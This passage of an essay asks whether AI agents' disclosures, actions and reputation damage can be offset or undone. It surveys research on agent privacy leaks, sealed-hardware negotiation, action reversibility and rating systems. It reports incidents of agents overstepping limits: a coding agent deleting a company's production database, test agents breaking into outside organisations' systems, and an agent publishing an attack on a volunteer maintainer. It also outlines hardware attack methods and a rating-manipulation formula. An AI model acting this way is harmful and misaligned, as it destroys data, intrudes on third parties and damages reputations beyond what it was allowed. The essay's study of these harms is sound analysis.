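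The leak rate here is the share of inappropriate facts that the first agent revealed in full. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it rose from about 1.6% after one turn of conversation to 4.9% after six. If 100 facts about a person were inappropriate to share, a rate of 4.9% would mean the agent revealed about five of them. The much higher figures from *AgentLeak* aren't directly comparable, because it counts even one revealed fact as a leak.

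Most of the leaking happened in the first two turns. Later turns added less, but nothing the other agent sent back could undo the earlier leaks. The threefold rise was the steepest in the study. Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 1% throughout, and the detailed figures show no rise for Qwen3-8B. The receiving model made little difference, with average leak rates between 2.3% and 2.6%.

Agents that were better at the task also tended to leak more. In six-turn conversations, Qwen3-4B-Thinking shared about 40% of what the task required and 4.0% of what it should have withheld, compared with 26% and 0.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Instructing agents to protect privacy cut leaks by about 61% on average with almost no loss of useful sharing, while instructing them to complete the task at all costs raised leaks by 39%.

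Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, and it isn't clear which way those would differ. In *Loose Lips*, Qwen3-30B leaked less than the two Qwen3-4B models, but it also shared less of the information the tasks needed.

### Secrets that software can forget

Everything so far assumes that whoever learns something remembers it. The best argument that a disclosure can be undone is that a program can let a buyer's agent inspect a secret and then erase both the secret and the agent's memory of it.

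The economist Kenneth Arrow described the problem this would solve. A buyer wants to examine information before paying for it, but a buyer who has examined it already has it. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose a solution for an inventor and an investor. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running inside. The sale then works like this:

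1. The inventor and the investor each send an agent into the sealed environment. The investor's agent has a maximum budget.
2. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the program deletes the whole session.

Suppose the invention would be worth 100 with the investor's backing and 40 if the inventor went ahead alone. Without the sealed environment, the investor could take whatever the inventor revealed, so the inventor reveals nothing and ends up with 40, and the investor gets nothing. With the sealed environment, the agents can split the extra 60 equally. The investor pays 70 for something worth 100, which leaves each of them 30 better off.

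Schlegel and Sun's *Conditional Recall* (2025) develops the more general theory. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen and done. Schlegel and Sun add a pill that makes a player permanently forget chosen information, and the other players can see that the player has taken it. The pill is a thought experiment for people, but sealed hardware could make software forget in the same way.

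A seller can even earn more by forgetting what a customer did before. In one of their examples, a shop sells to the same customer on two days and knows only that the most the customer would pay is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the first day, some customers refuse a good price that day to avoid a higher one on the second, and the shop earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. If it forgets, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns an average of 0.5 in total.

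Another example comes closest to netting. Two countries on the brink of war each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals negotiate on the basis of what they have seen, then take a pill that makes them forget it. Both disclosures disappear together, much as two equal debts do when they are netted. But each disappears because one general forgets what he saw. If only one general took the pill, his own country's secrets would remain fully exposed to the other country. The pill would work just as well if only one country had shown its weapons, whereas a debt can be set off only against an opposite debt.

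Deletion thus reverses a particular disclosure without an opposite disclosure. Stephenson and colleagues also exclude negative disclosures from their own model, because an agent making one would somehow have to leave the other side knowing less than before.

The sealed environment also protects information only while it stays inside. If the sale goes through, the investor receives the invention and can copy it. A and B have each already received 1,000 records outside the environment, and no later session can delete those copies. If the two agents had compared the records in a sealed environment and released only the conclusions, neither organisation would have received the other's files.

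Even if the program deletes everything else, the agents still learn whether they reached a deal, and this information adds up across sessions. If the laboratory's agent accepts only when a certain patient has a certain condition, a deal in one session reveals that the patient has it. Ten yes-or-no outcomes can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Schlegel and Sun avoid this repetition problem by assuming that a player can use the pill only once.

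### What the hardware and the agents must get right

Stephenson and colleagues accept that sealed hardware can fail, so they propose splitting the secret among several providers. In their example there are five, and any three could reconstruct it by colluding. If pₖ is the chance that a group of k colluders gets caught, C the penalty for each and ω the value of the secret, collusion doesn't pay as long as

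(1 − pₖ) · ω/k ≤ pₖ · C.

If three colluding providers have a 4.4% chance of getting caught and each would lose about $7.5 billion in future business, the arrangement can protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that conspiracies are easier to detect than single break-ins. If the three providers' chances of detection were independent, the limit would fall to about $340 million.

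For patient records, the formula has a more basic flaw. It compares what the thieves would gain with what they would lose, and leaves out the harm to patients. For example, a psychiatric file might sell for little on the black market, but its disclosure could still ruin the patient's life.

Even without collusion, someone with physical access to the server might defeat the protection. In *TEE.fail*, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University attached a device to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The data passing through was encrypted, but the same content could produce the same encrypted pattern, so the researchers could work out what the patterns meant. They recovered keys that sign attestations, which would let a machine pass the check while running a program outside the protection. Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this kind remain outside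 the scope of its technology's protections. If the laboratory hosted the sealed environment in its own server room, it would have the access such an attack requires.

Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed behind an AMD server processor's attestation key.

Stephenson and colleagues consider two errors the agents can make. The buyer's agent may offer the wrong price, and the seller's agent may reveal too little. Both are fairly harmless, because the budget limits overpayment, the seller's agent rejects low offers, and revealing too little only makes the deal smaller. The model omits the error that matters most for patients, in which an agent lets unneeded facts into the agreement that leaves the sealed environment. The results of *AgentLeak* suggest this error would be common without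 a filter.

Agents also have to know whether they are in a sealed environment at all, and they can judge this only from what they are told. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models play the inventor's agent with ten different inventions. Another model scored how much each reply gave away, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Over 2,000 runs, the averages were:

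| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| They are not sealed | 0.303 |
| They are sealed, with no proof | 0.445 |
| They are sealed, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| They are sealed, but the check failed | 0.091 |

In theory, the agent should reveal nothing in the first case and everything in the third. Every model disclosed less when the check failed, but a successful check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o disclosed much less than it had with no proof. The experiment used only messages about sealed hardware, not the hardware itself. Bottazzi and Park also treat disclosure as a sign of trust, though a model might withhold information for other reasons.

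For anyone with secrets to protect, the second row is the most worrying. An unproven claim raised disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest operator could get many agents to reveal more by telling them that nothing would leave the room.

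## Which actions by agents can be undone?

In the four-agent example, the insurer's agent deleted the supplier's only stock ledger, and the supplier's agent ordered the wrong equipment for the insurer from a seller that gives no refunds. Suppose the supplier must spend 60 to reconstruct the ledger, and the insurer spent 60 on equipment it has no use for. The two companies could agree that neither owes the other anything, but the supplier would still have no ledger and the insurer would still have the wrong equipment.

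We can compare this with two debts of 60 by writing each event as a change in the wealth of the insurer and the supplier, in that order. A debt that the insurer owes the supplier is (−60, +60) and the opposite debt is (+60, −60), so together they make (0, 0). The deleted ledger is (0, −60) and the wrong order is (−60, 0), so together they make (−60, −60). Each mistake cost one company 60 and gave the other nothing, so the second mistake adds to the total loss. If each company is liable for what its agent did, their claims for damages can cancel as money debts, but each company then bears its own loss.

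Undoing an action is different from offsetting it. Restoring the ledger from a backup would remove most of the supplier's loss, whatever happened to the insurer's order. The supplier's exposure therefore depends on whether the action that caused it can be undone, and on who can undo it.

### Four classes of action

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study what happens when a user changes an agent's instructions partway through a task. They sort actions by what it takes to reverse their effect on the outside world. A program can always restore an earlier version of the agent's own memory, so memory is not the obstacle. In the table, exec(a) is the change that action a makes, the circle means the change on its right happens first, and id means everything stays as it was.

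| Class | Condition | Example | Cost if the action turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action does not change the outside world | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Some action a⁻¹ exists such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | The cost of a⁻¹, usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | Always more than zero |
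| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data without a backup | The agent can no longer fully do what the user wants |

By these definitions, deleting the ledger was irreversible. The wrong order would have been compensable if the seller had taken the equipment back for a fee, so its class depends on the seller's terms as well as the agent's action.

Zhai and colleagues also give a formula for idempotent actions, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a), which means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. The formula alone does not guarantee that an action is harmless. Deleting a ledger satisfies it, but the ledger is lost. Actions in this class are harmless only because Zhai and colleagues also require that they change nothing.

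Zhai and colleagues' main result is that no algorithm can avoid the costs in the last two rows once the agent has acted. The proof is short because each case follows from the definitions. For example, a better model can't unsend an email. They conclude that only changes to the tools or the workflow, such as adding a way to cancel, can reduce these costs. But they also recommend delaying irreversible steps for as long as possible, which a better planner could do without any such changes.

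A good algorithm can at least keep useful work when an agent's instructions change. Zhai and colleagues have the agent go back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, and keep everything it did before that. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

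The definition of "compensable", however, only requires the result to be acceptable under the user's new instructions, not to the other party. If an agent emails a false accusation to a customer's bank and then sends a correction, the agent's user may be satisfied while the customer is not. When two agents have different principals, the injured side would also have to accept the result.

One irreversible step can make a whole sequence of actions irreversible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores each step an agent proposes from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (exactly reversible) and blocks the step if it can't find a good enough way to undo it. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step. Suppose an agent changes a setting it can restore (1), books a ticket it can cancel for a small fee (0.9) and sends a message to an outsider (0). The average is 0.63, but the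 sequence scores 0. Adding more reversible steps would raise the average without making the message any easier to recall. Scores combined by taking the minimum can't offset one another the way positive and negative sums of money do when added.

Kang and colleagues tested the program on six models in three kinds of customer service, and it improved average task scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, one small model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46, while the strongest model's fell from 0.66 to 0.54. These scores measure whether the agent did its job, not how much harm the program prevented. Kang and colleagues also call any way the program finds to undo an action a hypothesis, because it is untested when the agent acts.

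### What it takes to restore the earlier state

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The principal can put it back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The ledger's deletion can't be undone because no full record of the ledger remains. The insurer knows exactly what the state was before the wrong order, but it needs the seller's help to return to it, and the seller has already acted on the order. An audit log of an agent's actions may supply the record, but it doesn't give anyone the power to reverse them.

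Waghmare and Sufi used these requirements in a five-level scale and applied it to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They labeled each tool by the broadest effect it can have.

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | 18 (3.4%) |
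| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | 115 (21.5%) |

Most of the tools only read things. Of the 203 that can change something, 57% are in R4 and 24% are in R1 or R2. R4 includes every tool that deliberately sends content to outsiders, because deleting a message does not undo the disclosure.

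These figures are rough. They count tools, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions, and labelling each tool by its broadest effect raises them. The labels are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 ratings (50.7%) matched the draft labels, while 67 rated the tool as harder to reverse and 6 as easier.

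The match rate can't show which set of labels is right, because there was only one reviewer, who is also a co-author. But the disagreement was especially large over exact restoration. The sample included all 31 tools labeled R1, and Sufi gave that rating to only two tools. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it, which can't be determined from the tool alone.

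An agent can't rely on the tools' own descriptions either. MCP has hints for marking a tool as, for instance, read-only or destructive, but none for marking an action as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi could compare hints with draft labels for 481 tools, and the class implied by the hints differed from the label for 118 of them.

The same action may fall into different classes depending on the browser and the type of text field. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab that contained unsaved text and then reopened it. Text in a plain form field came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

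### When undoing erases someone else's work

Actions also become harder to reverse over time, because other people build on them. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, sometimes followed by a colleague's edit, and then tried three ways to remove the agent's change. They repeated each case with four versions of the file and got the same result every time.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the old file | Restore it only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the versions |
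|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Works |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

The result was similar in a database, where the agent created a table, a colleague added a row, and deleting the table destroyed the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so comparing it with the starting state would have shown a perfect recovery. In Git, which keeps successive versions of files, going back one version removed the colleague's later version and kept the agent's.

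A little algebra explains the pattern. Let s be the starting state, a the agent's action and b the colleague's later one, so that the current state is b(a(s)). Restoring the old copy gives s, which loses b. The desired result is b(s), the state with the colleague's work and without the agent's. Applying the inverse of a gives a⁻¹(b(a(s))). If the order of a and b makes no difference, then b(a(s)) = a(b(s)), and so

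a⁻¹(b(a(s))) = a⁻¹(a(b(s))) = b(s).

Applying the inverse of an agent's action can remove that action and leave everything else unchanged. This works when agents edit separate paragraphs, but generally not when they edit the same line.

Additions and subtractions of money can always be reversed without disturbing later transactions. If a clinic pays 100 by mistake on Monday and receives 30 on Tuesday, returning the 100 on Friday doesn't affect Tuesday's payment. For the same reason, a clearing house can collect a month's debts and net them in any order. Other actions can become irreversible with time. If a supplier started a new ledger after its old one was deleted, and later found a copy of the old one, replacing the new ledger with that copy would destroy the new entries.

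The experiments were small and chosen to test particular claims about recovery, so they don't show how often such losses occur. Waghmare and Sufi also made the edits one after another. Simultaneous edits, which are likely when many agents share a system, could cause further problems.

### What happened when agents destroyed data

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which took about nine seconds. The volume held the real database, and the backups on it appeared to be gone too. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the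 company had lost three months of reservations.

Railway, the hosting company, restored all the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive getting involved, using separate copies it kept at another site in case of disasters. PocketOS couldn't have done this by itself. The deletion was therefore R3 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, though for a day or so it looked like R4.

The 30 hours of disruption could not be undone. Both PocketOS and its car-rental customers bore that loss, according to the AI Incident Database. The customers had no part in the agent's mistake, and most of them probably didn't know that PocketOS was using an agent.

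Recovery was harder because the agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface rather than its website. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account from Railway, that anyone who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface, which would have made the agent's deletion reversible.

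*Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a post on Railway's forum by a less lucky customer called denseflux, describes an agent that connected a new program to the wrong database and overwrote its contents. The user had a cheap plan with no backups. An automated reply stated that Railway doesn't restore data after actions that users initiate, and the user expected to spend many hours, if not days, retyping the data. This is one person's account, but it suggests how much recovery can depend on the provider's goodwill.

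Agents have also harmed organisations that never agreed to deal with them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and access keys, hired outside investigators and advised its users to change their own keys. It found no sign of tampering with public models, according to the news site The Record, but the agents had reached some internal datasets. Replacing a stolen key makes it useless, but there is no comparable way to undo access to a dataset.

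A victim also has to notice the damage before it can ask anyone to reverse it. Anthropic reviewed its own tests that month and found that Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed. The earliest incidents dated from April, so a 48-hour window for undoing them would have closed months earlier.

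### Rollback as a service

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes rollback infrastructure to make recovery less dependent on luck. It would combine a mechanism for voiding or reversing an agent's actions with a way for people to request this. Parts of it already exist, since banks can void fraudulent payments and social media companies can take down posts. Agents would need such mechanisms in more areas, and on a larger scale if attackers often hijack them.

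Rollbacks could also make people more willing to let their agents trade. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, two users agree to reverse a transaction between their agents if an independent third party finds that one agent tricked the other into ignoring its instructions. But little research on agents covers recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found far more on storing and retrieving that information than on repairing mistakes, and it calls rollback the rarest capability.

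The companies that would have to reverse transactions may resist. For example, an online shop can't plan its stock if customers' agents cancel orders at unpredictable rates. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits are large enough, as the US did when it gave consumers a legal right to dispute fraudulent card charges.

The wrong order shows why sellers might object. If the seller had to refund the insurer's 60 and could resell the equipment for only 45, it would lose 15. The total loss would fall from 60 to 15, because the equipment would go to someone who can use it, but the seller would bear that loss even though it made no mistake.

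Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some actions cannot be rolled back. If an agent injures someone while operating a robot, the injury can only be prevented or compensated for. They count leaking sensitive data among the unintended actions that a standard process could undo, but a leak can be undone only if nobody has kept a copy.

Chan and colleagues also warn of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose 5% of an agent's orders are wrong, each wrong order costs the user 100, and a check that would catch every mistake costs 2 per order. Without rollbacks, the check saves the user an average of 5 per order, so it is worth buying. If rollbacks are free, the check saves the user nothing, and sellers or the rollback service must deal with the mistakes. If the user must pay the first 50 of each reversal, the check saves an average of 2.5 per order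 and is worth buying again. Chan and colleagues suggest such terms, along with insurance premiums.

### Contracts, waivers and filings

Some actions change people's legal rights and duties, such as signing a contract, waiving a right or filing a document with a court. Restoring the computer's earlier state doesn't reverse them. If an agent accepts an offer and then deletes its acceptance message, the contract still exists. The contract also still exists if the agent's owner resets its memory to the moment before it accepted, although the agent's memory no longer includes it.

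How a legal act can be reversed depends on the act. The parties to a contract can usually release each other from it, but both must agree. Someone who has waived a right may need the consent of whoever benefits from the waiver to get it back. A court may allow a party to withdraw or correct a filing, but that doesn't restore a deadline that passed in the meantime. An opposite act by someone else doesn't reverse the first one. If two companies' agents each give up the right to appeal in separate lawsuits, neither company gets its appeal back.

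The law sometimes lets one side out of a contract because of an error. In the United States, the main rules are in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed its terms. Section 10 gives two ways out, and the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* contains that state's version.

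One of them protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 11 instead of 1. The individual can escape the consequences if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return or destroy what arrived, and not have benefited from it. The District of Columbia's version, which Justia publishes, doesn't let a contract remove this right. But the right covers only people who make their own mistakes, so it would not help the insurer, because an agent placed the wrong order.

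Companies can use the other rule too. It applies if both sides agree on a security procedure for detecting errors, only one side follows it, and the other would have detected the error had it done the same. Suppose a clinic and a seller agree that each will check every order against an approved quantity. The clinic's agent checks an order for 50 units, but a fault changes it to 500 in transmission, and the seller's agent skips its own check. The clinic can then avoid the order. If neither rule applies, the parties have to rely on their contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

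The newer *Model Law on Automated Contracting* deals more directly with agents that make mistakes of their own. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted it in 2024 as a template for national laws. Its default rule legally attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected result alone does not change this.

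Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, softens this rule. The other party can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- The party responsible for the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or ought to have known, that it was unexpected.

If a seller's agent offers a 5,000-euro machine for 5 euros, for example, the buyer ought to realise that something has gone wrong. If a buyer's agent orders 60 pumps instead of 50, the seller probably has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the order stands. The insurer's wrong order would stand for the same reason, unless it was obviously strange. If it stands, the insurer might have a claim against the supplier, whose agent made the mistake, but not against the seller.

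The second condition is hard to apply when the other party also uses an agent, because a court would have to decide what a company knew about a message that only its software had read. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and used, but left the question to judges. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* partly avoids this difficulty for companies that agree on a checking procedure, since a court can then ask whether each side followed it.

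Companies can also write their own rules for reversing mistakes. UNCITRAL mentions algorithmic trading platforms that reverse erroneous trades under their own rules, and the model law leaves such agreements in force. Like agreements to set off debts, these rules bind only those who have joined, so they couldn't require a seller outside the platform to take back the insurer's equipment.

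## Does damage to one reputation offset damage to another?

In the four-agent example, the laboratory (B) and the insurer (C) each published a false bad rating of the other. They could reconcile and drop any claims against each other, but people who had read the ratings might still believe them.

An agent's reputation is what third parties believe about it or its principal. Suppose B and C each had nine ratings of 90 out of 100 before each gave the other a 0. Both averages fall to 81. A hospital that needs a laboratory sees B at 81, perhaps next to a competitor at 90, and C's fall doesn't make B look better. No agreement between B and C changes what the hospital believes. Holtz and Fradkin note in *Tit for Tat?* that platforms also use ratings to remove bad participants, so B could lose access to a whole market because of a false rating.

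The two ratings might partly cancel in special cases. If B and C were the only two laboratories in town, equal damage would leave their ranking unchanged, so a customer who had to use one would choose as before. Both would still lose customers who could go elsewhere. A reader who saw both ratings might guess that they came from a quarrel and ignore them. But someone who looks only at B's average won't notice the quarrel, and readers who routinely ignore paired bad ratings will also ignore accurate ones.

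### When eBay let traders cancel their ratings

From 2004 to 2008, the online marketplace eBay had something close to a netting system for reputations. After a sale, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. If both later agreed, they could withdraw their ratings.

eBay's main score also netted the ratings within each trader's record, by subtracting negatives from positives. A trader with 100 positives and 10 negatives had the same score, 90, as one with 90 positives and no negatives. Only a separate figure, the percentage of positive ratings, showed the difference.

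*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) analysed about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. Both did so in 64% of sales, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer rated second. Sellers who answered a negative rating with another negative took a median of about 18 hours to do so.

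Retaliation showed up in less than 1.2% of the sales that both sides rated, but the threat of it probably kept many other buyers from complaining. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that eBay buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of their purchases, far more than the published ratings suggested.

The withdrawal option gave sellers a further reason to retaliate, because a seller who had not given the buyer a bad rating had nothing to trade for the removal of the buyer's. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) reports that one adviser recommended this tactic to sellers in 2007. In the paper's eBay data, sellers who had retaliated against a negative rating asked for mutual withdrawal 39% of the time, compared with 16% for sellers who had not responded, but the retaliators' requests were no more successful. About 16%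 of buyers' negative ratings were eventually removed, including some removed without mutual withdrawal, such as those eBay deleted because the buyer never paid.

The eBay data didn't show which traders had behaved badly, so Bolton and colleagues also set up markets in a laboratory. Buyers decided whether to pay, and sellers chose the quality of the goods, from 0 to 100%. The buyer and seller then rated each other and had a chance to put things right. In some markets, they could agree as a last step to change any negative ratings to positive ones.

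| | No withdrawal | Mutual withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who paid at first | 80% | 57% |
| Average quality at first | 43% | 33% |
| Pairs who first rated each other negative | 14% | 47% |
| Pairs with two positive ratings at the end | 64% | 67% |
| Buyers who never paid but ended with a positive rating | 5% | 50% |
| Sellers of low quality (below 40%) who ended with a positive rating | 2% | 48% |

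Final ratings looked much the same whether or not traders could withdraw them, but they were a far weaker guide to who had behaved well when withdrawal was allowed. Some traders paid or improved the goods after a bad rating, which narrowed the gaps in behaviour, and the difference in final quality was not statistically significant. Many buyers who had paid also refused to withdraw a rating until the seller put things right, even if this left them with a negative rating of their own.

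Canceling two ratings against each other may remove a warning for the next buyer, whereas strangers usually don't need to know about debts that have been canceled this way. Deleting the ratings in the example wouldn't cause this harm, because both are false. But a platform that lets any pair of traders cancel their ratings can't limit this to false ones unless someone checks them.

A small change to the rule, letting traders withdraw ratings they had given without the other side's consent, seems to help. A trader who retaliates then no longer gains a veto over the withdrawal. Bolton, Breuer and colleagues (2023) tested this change in a laboratory experiment in *Fixing feedback revision rules in online markets*, and found that it reduced the incentive to game the ratings and led to more cooperation.

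### Making retaliation harder

eBay tried to stop retaliation by changing who could see and answer a rating. In spring 2007 it added detailed ratings that only buyers could give, and it showed sellers only the averages. Of the buyers who gave the lowest detailed rating, about 15% still left a positive public one. These buyers had a 0.4% chance of getting a negative rating back, against 47% for those who were negative in public as well. In 2008 eBay abolished mutual withdrawal and stopped sellers from giving buyers neutral or negative ratings.

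Airbnb let guests and hosts keep rating each other but changed when the ratings appeared. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports a large field experiment comparing reviews published immediately with reviews hidden until both guest and host had written one. Hiding them led to more reviews, less retaliation and lower ratings.

Better ratings don't necessarily improve a market by much. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Platform Papers), Fradkin writes that the team could not detect any effect of the Airbnb change on market outcomes, even with large samples. The evidence that traders distort ratings when they can retaliate is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much the distortion harms the market.

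### What a bad reputation costs

Losing its reputation can cost a firm much more than legal penalties. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that US regulators had pursued for misleading accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. They estimated the reputational loss at more than 7.5 times the penalties, based on the fall in the share price after subtracting the penalties and the part that corrected the earlier overstatement.

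*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) found a similar ratio in Britain, where firms' reputational losses were about nine times their fines. But firms fined for wronging outsiders, rather than customers, investors or others who traded with them, suffered no comparable loss of reputation.

Two equally bad ratings can therefore do unequal damage. If B's customers can switch laboratories tomorrow but C's have signed up for a year, B may lose 200 while C loses 20. The ratios don't transfer to B and C, because they come from firms whose offences a regulator had confirmed, and a false rating from a rival might persuade fewer people.

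Agents also differ from firms in that their owners can easily rename them. An owner who registers an agent under a new name leaves behind all its ratings, good and bad. A bad reputation can therefore hurt the owner roughly no more than starting again as an unknown would. This limit doesn't protect a principal whom customers know by name, such as the clinic. Easy renaming also makes customers warier of honest newcomers, who look just like agents renamed to escape bad ratings.

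Copying causes a different problem. If ten companies run the same agent under ten names, a bad rating for one copy may be due to a fault that all ten share, and customers of the other nine won't see that rating. But if the fault lies in that one company's instructions, blaming the other copies would be unfair.

### How agents' reputations are recorded

The registries under the ERC-8004 standard opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected everything in the registries up to 13 May, about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

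Each agent has an identity token that its owner can sell. Ratings attach to the token's number, so a buyer also acquires a record that somebody else earned. A rating consists of a number and up to two free-form labels. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and operators, who can get around the ban by opening a new account. Reviewers can revoke their ratings, but the registry marks them as revoked and never deletes them. Anyone can reply to a rating.

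Reputation ratings don't share a unit. Some run from 0 to 5, others run from 0 to 100, and some record an agent's revenue in dollars. Even for ratings labeled "review", reviewers on Ethereum used both the 0–5 and 0–100 scales, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. Subtracting one such rating from another would often be meaningless, even if reputations could otherwise offset each other.

A single rating can also move an average to almost any value, because the registries accept numbers up to 10³⁸ in either direction. To move an average m of n ratings to a target τ, an attacker submits

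v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

If B has nine ratings of 90 and C submits −810, B's average drops to 0. B could restore it by getting a friend to submit +990. An opposite rating can therefore cancel the damage to B's average, though not the damage to B's reputation. That rating has to go on B's own record, because ratings of C don't affect B's average, and B's record would then contain two false ratings instead of one.

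Submitting a rating costs a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. Even if the registries capped ratings at 100, an attacker could push the typical agent's average above 90 with one extra perfect score.

Few ratings come with any sign of a real transaction. Xiong and colleagues found no proof of payment and no link to a task for 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and nearly all on BSC. They also traced where reviewers' accounts got their first funds and flagged groups of accounts that shared a source.

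| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once the flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of funds is only indirect evidence, since one platform might fund accounts for many separate users. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether the manipulation cost anyone money.

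They recommend requiring evidence of a transaction, using medians instead of averages and limiting the influence of each funder. Any reliability records that a clearing hub kept would need similar protection.

### An agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a post attacking the character of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. The agent was responding to Shambaugh's rejection of its code under a rule that a human must take part in every contribution. Shambaugh recounts the attack in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). According to 404 Media, the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping".

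The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted by itself, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post. The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online. The news site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the incident because it contained quotes fabricated by AI.

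An equally harsh post about MJ Rathbun would not have helped Shambaugh, and it would hardly have hurt the agent's operator, whose name nobody knew. Shambaugh instead asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked the code-hosting site GitHub to keep the agent's account online so that the public could see what had happened. Deleting everything would have removed the evidence against the agent along with the attack.

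### How reputations recover

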